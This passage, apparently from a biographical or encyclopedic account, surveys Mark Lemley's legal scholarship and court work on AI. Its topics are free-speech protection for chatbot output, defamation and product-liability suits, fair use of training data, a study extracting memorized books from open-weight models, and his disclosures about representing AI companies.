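Lemley's other 2023 article on AI speech makes this obstacle harder to avoid. In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, Lemley, Henderson and Volokh (2023) said they were "inclined to say yes" to First Amendment protection for what generative AI produces. Eugene Volokh is a free speech scholar who had earlier written with Lemley about virtual reality. The article relies mainly on the rights of users to read what they choose and to use software to express themselves, and to some extent on the rights of the companies that create the systems. It does not claim that AI systems themselves have rights. The argument about readers has a precedent in a 1965 Supreme Court decision, which protected Americans' right to receive political mail from abroad without deciding whether the foreign senders had any rights.

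First Amendment protection would make new restrictions on AI output harder to defend in court, but it would not make AI companies immune from liability. Volokh (2024) explained in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability* that defamation and the other established exceptions still apply.

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that this could have dire consequences for AI safety laws. He argued that a chatbot can produce ideas that neither its maker nor its user ever had. In his view, its answer is no more the user's speech than another person's answer would be, and no more the company's speech than a child's remarks are the parents'. He would still give some protection to listening and to tools that help people speak, but less than the law gives to speech itself.

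The two sides would probably agree that a law against chatbots criticizing the president is unconstitutional, since it would censor what people can read. They differ more over safety rules, such as a ban on models that explain how to make a nerve agent. Salib has the better case here, because there is little value in protecting instructions that nobody meant to communicate and that could kill many people. In *A New Frontier for an International Right with No Frontiers*, Aswad (2026) found scholars still divided on whether AI output deserves protection.

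In 2023 Lemley was also defending AI developers in copyright suits. Such companies would benefit from free speech protection and the proposed safe harbor, but dropping the state-of-mind requirement would expose them to more defamation claims.

### Court rulings since 2023

Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI for defamation in 2023 after ChatGPT told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzling from a gun rights group. In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI. ChatGPT had warned the journalist that it could make mistakes, and he had quickly realized that the story was false. The judge also found no proof of negligence, of the higher degree of fault that a public figure must show, or of harm to Walters.

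The ruling closely fits the 2023 analysis, in which Henderson and colleagues predicted that a disclaimer would help a company only if it led the user to disbelieve the output, and that public figures would struggle to prove fault. A private person whose employer believed a similar story would have a much stronger case.

Two days later a federal judge in Florida declined to dismiss most of a lawsuit against Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI. Megan Garcia had sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to one of the service's chatbots. The judge was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. But she let the company raise its users' right to receive that output, the kind of right Lemley and his colleagues had mainly relied on.

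She also let Garcia argue that the app was a defective product, as long as the claims concerned its design and not the ideas it expressed. Henderson and colleagues had largely set product liability aside, noting that courts had not applied it to pure speech. Product liability turned out to be promising for plaintiffs because they can challenge the lack of age checks, for example, without proving what anyone at the company knew about a particular conversation. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before trial. Neither OpenAI nor Character Technologies had relied on Section 230, so these cases did not test how far it covers chatbots.

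### Regulation and competition

According to Lemley's résumé, he testified on AI regulation before the California Senate's judiciary and privacy committees on January 8, 2026. On March 7 and 8, he took part in a Stanford conference on the same subject for state supreme court justices. In the 2023 liability article, he and his co-authors mentioned two alternatives to lawsuits. An agency could write technical rules, or the government could require companies to show that their safeguards are adequate before release, as in the European Union's approach.

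Lemley has also warned that regulation can protect the largest companies. In "Coopting Disruption" (2025), he and Matthew Wansley, a professor at Cardozo School of Law, argued that no start-up had displaced Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta or Microsoft in twenty years because these companies had learned to absorb their challengers. The companies invest in start-ups, control access to data and computing that the start-ups need, lobby for rules that newcomers can hardly afford to follow, and buy the firms that still threaten them. AI was one of their main examples. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, and in 2024 it hired most of the staff of another AI start-up, Inflection, without buying the company.

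Lemley and Wansley wanted courts to examine purchases of start-ups more closely and to stop dominant companies from denying competitors access to their services. They also called for stricter enforcement of a 1914 law against serving on the boards of competing companies at once. Their account explains Inflection better than it explains OpenAI or Anthropic, which took billions of dollars from Microsoft, Amazon and Google and still became their competitors.

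## Generative AI and copyright, as scholar and as counsel

Lemley's work on copyright had already addressed control over data, which he and Wansley counted among the advantages of the largest technology companies. Developers usually copy millions of texts, pictures or recordings to train an AI system, and copyright covers nearly all of this material. In *Fair Learning* (2021), Lemley and Bryan Casey, his co-author on the robot papers, argued that such copying should usually be fair use. They warned that otherwise only companies like Google and Facebook, which had collected data for other purposes, might be able to compete in AI.

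### Learning from copyrighted works

Copyright protects the way authors express themselves but leaves facts and ideas free for anyone to use. People can take the ideas from a book by reading it, but a machine has to copy the whole work first, including the protected parts. A company that trains a self-driving car on a photograph needs only the fact that the photograph shows a stop sign, not the photographer's choice of lighting. Lemley and Casey relied on a 1992 case in which the game maker Accolade copied Sega's software to learn how to make its own games run on Sega's console. The Ninth Circuit ruled this fair use because Accolade had to copy the code to reach functional parts that copyright does not protect.

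Lemley and Casey proposed that the first fair use factor, the purpose of the use, should presumptively favor anyone who copies a work to learn its unprotected parts. The presumption would hold even if the work was highly creative and the developer copied all of it, facts that normally count against fair use under the second and third factors. Market harm, the fourth factor, would outweigh the presumption only if the use directly interfered with the work's core market, and lost license fees from AI companies would not be enough. They thought it impractical to get licenses from millions of separate copyright owners, so requiring them would stop the training without getting the owners paid.

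They also made an exception for developers who want the expression itself, such as one who trains a system to write songs in the style of Ariana Grande. Those songs may compete with hers. Fair use then becomes a "much tougher" question, they wrote, although the training might still qualify. In 2021 they could treat such systems as a minority, but these are now the systems that most copyright owners sue over.

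In *Generative AI's Illusory Case for Fair Use*, Charlesworth (2025), a former general counsel of the US Copyright Office, used this exception to argue against the wider argument. She argued that courts had excused copying for purposes such as search or compatibility, where the copier did not exploit the author's expression. In her view, generative AI companies do exploit it, because they use novels and songs to produce more writing and music. She also argued that training encodes the works in the model, and that a growing market in training licenses undermines the claim that licensing is impractical.

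Charlesworth is right about the role of expression, since a model that had learned only facts could not imitate a singer. The licensing market also weakens one of the main practical arguments in *Fair Learning*, at least for large publishers and record companies. But her claim that models store the works they train on is too broad, as experiments by Lemley and others later showed.

Two other critics questioned the comparison with human learning. Brauneis (2024) pointed out in *Copyright and the Training of Human Authors and Generative Machines* that human authors usually pay, directly or indirectly, for the works they learn from. Atkinson argued in *If AI Can Pirate the Internet, Why Can’t You?* that any excuse for a machine would work at least as well for a person, so courts should excuse both or neither. Lemley and Casey had partly accepted this. They wanted fair learning to protect people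 too, such as scientists who photocopy journal articles to get the data, but it would not protect someone who downloads a film to enjoy it. Brauneis's point is harder to answer, because a novelist who reads other novels mainly to learn how to write still has to buy or borrow them.

Lemley became more cautious about generative models. In "Foundation Models and Fair Use" (2023), he, Peter Henderson and four other Stanford researchers warned that fair use might not cover output that resembles the training data, especially if it harms the market for the original. In their experiments, popular models produced text very similar to copyrighted works. They reviewed ways to reduce the risk, including filtering training data and output, and using training methods that limit the influence of any single work. They also suggested the law could offer a safe harbor to developers who use strong safeguards,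 much as Lemley and his co-authors proposed for defamation that year.

### Three clients and three lawsuits

By the time that paper appeared, Lemley was also defending AI companies in court. In January 2023 a group of artists sued Stability AI, whose Stable Diffusion model generates images. The company's lawyers argued in *Andersen v. Stability AI* that training a model does not mean memorizing pictures and that Stable Diffusion does not store any. The judge dismissed the claim that the model was automatically a "derivative work", meaning a new work based on an existing one, such as a translation. In August 2024 he allowed the artists' amended copyright claims against Stability to go forward.

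Lemley also represented Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, which the novelist Richard Kadrey, the comedian Sarah Silverman and other authors brought in 2023 over how Meta trained its Llama models. His third client was Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Andrea Bartz and two other writers sued the company in 2024.

In June 2025 the judges in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* both ruled that the training was fair use, but Judge William Alsup held in *Bartz* that Anthropic had no right to build a permanent library of pirated books. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had offered too little evidence of market harm. Lee (2025), a law professor who testified to the Senate about the rulings, agreed with both judges that training serves a highly transformative purpose.

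Chhabria nevertheless described a harm that could defeat fair use in later cases. As Mass Law Blog explained, his "market dilution" theory is that AI could flood the market with competing books even if it never repeats an author's words. This is a serious problem for *Fair Learning*, in which Lemley and Casey would let the fourth factor prevail only if the use interfered directly with a work's core market. It is unclear whether a flood of new but different books would count. In February 2025 a Delaware judge had rejected fair use for Ross Intelligence, which trained a legal research tool on a competitor's summaries of cases. That ruling is easier to reconcile with the article because Ross was building a direct substitute.

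Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book, to settle the claims over pirated copies. The ruling for Meta left open a claim that the company had also distributed pirated books while downloading them.

Lemley had left Meta's defense five months before that ruling. On January 13, 2025, he announced on LinkedIn that he had "fired" the company because of chief executive Mark Zuckerberg's "descent into toxic masculinity and Neo-Nazi madness", according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Lawyer Lemley Quits AI Case Citing Zuckerberg ‘Descent’* (2025). Meta had just ended its diversity programs and its fact-checking of Facebook posts. Wired's *‘Neo-Nazi Madness’* (2025) reported that it had also changed its rules to let users call gay and transgender people mentally ill. Lemley still thought Meta was on the right side of the copyright dispute and hoped it would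 win.

### How much of a book a model contains

In these lawsuits, copyright owners often say that AI models store their works, and developers reply that the models contain only statistical relationships. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested both claims in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. A. Feder Cooper, a computer scientist now at Yale, designed and ran the experiments, and Lemley and Amy Cyphert of West Virginia University led the legal analysis.

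They studied 14 open-weight models, whose developers let anyone download the weights, the numbers that determine what a model produces. The 200 books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that Meta and others had used for training. The researchers picked half at random and chose the rest to include famous books, obscure ones and works by the authors suing Meta.

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The researchers gave each model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. This is the product of the individual probabilities:

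p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

The product of so many numbers below 1 is usually tiny. If every token had a probability of 0.9, the model would produce the passage only about once in 200 attempts. To produce it half the time, the model would need an average (geometric mean) probability of about 0.986 per token, because 0.986 to the 50th power is roughly 0.5. Models almost never assign such high probabilities to the tokens of a long passage unless they have memorized it. The researchers set their threshold at a probability of 0.1 percent for the whole passage, or an average of about 0.871 per token.

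They then moved ten characters forward and repeated the calculation through the end of the book, which took about 27,000 steps for *The Great Gatsby*. To check the method, they also tested Llama models on books published after the models were trained. Apart from standard copyright notices and well-known quotations, no passage in those books came close to the threshold.

Most models had memorized little or nothing of most books. The most striking exceptions came from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which had memorized nearly all of George Orwell's *1984* and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, though only about 0.6 percent of passages across Books3 as a whole. The table shows how much of each of two books lies in passages that a model would produce with at least the stated probability. One of them, the novel *Sandman Slim*, is by Kadrey, for whom the case against Meta is named.

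| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

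A low extraction rate does not prove that a book is absent from a model. The researchers could extract about 12.5 percent of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts, but nearly 80 percent with 800-token prompts. The developer's choices also affect how much a model memorizes. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 49 percent of *The Alchemist*, while models of similar size from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba had memorized 4 and 6 percent.

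Prompting with 50 tokens at a time is an impractical way to pirate a book, because the user would need about half of the book to get the other half. The researchers therefore tried a more direct method on *Harry Potter*. They gave Llama 3.1 70B only the opening text, "Mr. and Mrs. D", and had it continue from its own output, using a search for the most probable text. With some help at the chapter breaks, the model produced nearly the whole 304-page book. The result scored 0.992 for similarity to the original, where 1 is a perfect match.

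Authors whose books a model has memorized can use these findings to argue that the model itself is an unlawful copy or derivative work, and that a company distributes another copy each time someone downloads it. A court can award up to $150,000 per infringed work and order the destruction of infringing copies. The findings also make it harder for developers to rely on the ruling that let Google scan books for its search service. That court thought hackers were unlikely to get at the scanned books, whereas researchers did extract a book from Llama.

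The same results weaken other authors' cases. Kadrey would struggle to show that any of these models contains much of *Sandman Slim*. A developer can also blame users who need hundreds of prompts to extract a passage. Because memorization varies so much from book to book, Cooper and colleagues thought such claims unsuitable for class actions, in which a few people sue on behalf of a large group. That objection does not apply to claims about downloading pirated books, so Alsup could let the writers sue Anthropic on behalf of a large class.

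The models in the study are now old, but Cooper (2026) wrote in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that some leading commercial models have also memorized enormous amounts of copyrighted material. Cooper also warned people planning lawsuits not to rely on a rival study that reported near-total memorization of some books. That study's main measure counted matches of only five words, while researchers generally require about 37 to rule out coincidence.

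### When a model contains a copy

When a model has memorized a book, its weights make certain words more likely to appear in its output, but they contain no readable text. Courts had never had to decide whether something that might or might not produce a work is a copy of it, and in November 2025 two European courts disagreed. A Munich court found that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics, while the High Court in London found that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of the photographs used to train it.

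In their 2026 article on "probabilistic copies", Lemley and Cooper predicted that US courts would take a practical approach and find a copy of a particular work in a model only if the work is straightforward to extract. On this test, Llama 3.1 70B would probably contain *Harry Potter*, since six tokens and a short program were enough to extract it, but it would not contain *Sandman Slim*.

Lemley and Cooper did not like the result they predicted, and suggested changes to the law. One difficulty is that extraction methods keep improving, so a model could be lawful when released and count as containing thousands of copies a year later, although nobody had changed it. The test could also be harder on open-weight models, because a company that runs a model on its own computers can block suspicious prompts and filter the answers. In the memorization study, Cooper and colleagues saw no good policy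 reason to treat open-weight models more harshly, but they were reluctant to protect developers who had made memorization more likely, for example by deliberately duplicating books in the training data.

### Who owns what AI produces

US copyright law requires a human author, so nobody owns pictures or text that a machine produces on its own. In "How Generative AI Turns Copyright Upside Down" (2024), Lemley argued that this will shift protection from the AI system's output to the user's prompt. Someone who writes an elaborate prompt may contribute some creativity, but the AI system does most of the work that copyright traditionally rewards. Prompts are also often closer to ideas, which copyright does not protect.

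The change would also affect proof of copying. Courts normally treat a strong similarity between two works as evidence that one person copied the other. But two people who separately ask the same model for a watercolor of a fox in the snow may get similar pictures without seeing each other's prompts. Lemley concluded that courts might have to abandon the similarity test or apply it very differently. This analysis works best for people who accept the system's output unchanged, since an illustrator who repaints half the picture has a conventional claim to the repainted parts.

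In "The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions" (2025), Lemley and Henderson applied similar reasoning to the AI companies. These companies often forbid customers to use a model's output to build competing models. Lemley and Henderson doubted that courts would enforce many such terms, partly because copyright probably protects neither the output nor the model weights. That conclusion is unfavorable to developers, including companies like those Lemley defended.

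Software companies face the same question about ownership. If a programmer only describes what a program should do and an AI system writes it, the code may have no human author and therefore no copyright. Lemley's June 2026 résumé lists an article on the subject with Henderson, "The End of Software Copyright", as in process. Programmers could still own the copyright in the parts they wrote or substantially revised, and companies that keep their code secret could rely on contracts and trade secret law. Open-source projects would have a bigger problem, because they publish their code and use copyright licenses to control what others do with it.

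### Scholarship and clients

Long before the AI cases, Lemley helped write rules for scholars with outside interests. In 2016 he, Robin Feldman, Jonathan Masur and Arti Rai published an "Open Letter on Ethical Norms in IP Scholarship". They were concerned about companies that paid for research on policies in which they had a stake, and urged scholars to disclose such support, refuse money that gave a sponsor control over the results, and share their data where possible.

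Disclosure lets readers look for bias but does not remove it. A lawyer has to argue for the client, while a scholar is supposed to follow the evidence. A professor's articles can also help clients even when no client pays for them. The *Amicus Brief of IP Law Professors* in *Kadrey*, the case in which Lemley had represented Meta, cited *Fair Learning*. Charlesworth called it interesting that Lemley was defending Stability AI after acknowledging that training on expression raises a harder fair use question.

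The timing gives Lemley a partial defense. He and Casey published *Fair Learning* two years before the first of his three AI cases began, so he did not invent the argument for those clients. His later research also produced evidence that the clients' opponents could use. The first version of the memorization study appeared in May 2025, while Meta was waiting for Chhabria's ruling, and its most damaging results concerned Meta's model.

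In that study, Lemley disclosed that he had represented AI companies in copyright litigation but did not name them. A reader could therefore learn that Llama had memorized *Harry Potter* but hardly any of *Sandman Slim* without learning from the disclosure that Lemley had defended Meta against Kadrey. In the 2026 article, Lemley and Cooper named all three cases on the first page and said that they had used no company's confidential information.
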